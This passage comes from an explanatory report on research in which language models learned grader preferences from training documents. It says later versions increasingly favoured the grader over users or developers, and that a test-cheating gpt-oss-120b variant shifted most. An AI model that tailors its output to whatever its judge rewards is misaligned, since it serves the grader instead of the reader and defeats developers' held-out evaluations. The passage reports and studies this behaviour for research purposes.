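The researchers put the beliefs into training documents because a capable model might treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They also tried harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation marks to use in code. On average across 14 programming evaluations, later model versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. The average changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

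In a further experiment, they used a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that had been trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

These experiments did not involve summaries or medical reports, and the o3 versions were not the released product. They are relevant to report generation because a reader's interests often differ from a judge's rubric, as with the long answers that satisfied a rubric but lost to shorter ones when the judges had no rubric. A model that has learned to work out what its judge rewards could tailor its writing to each new judge, including one the developer had kept for testing. Outside researchers cannot repeat the o3 experiment because OpenAI has not released those intermediate versions, but they can apply the same method to open models trained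 on their own rewards.
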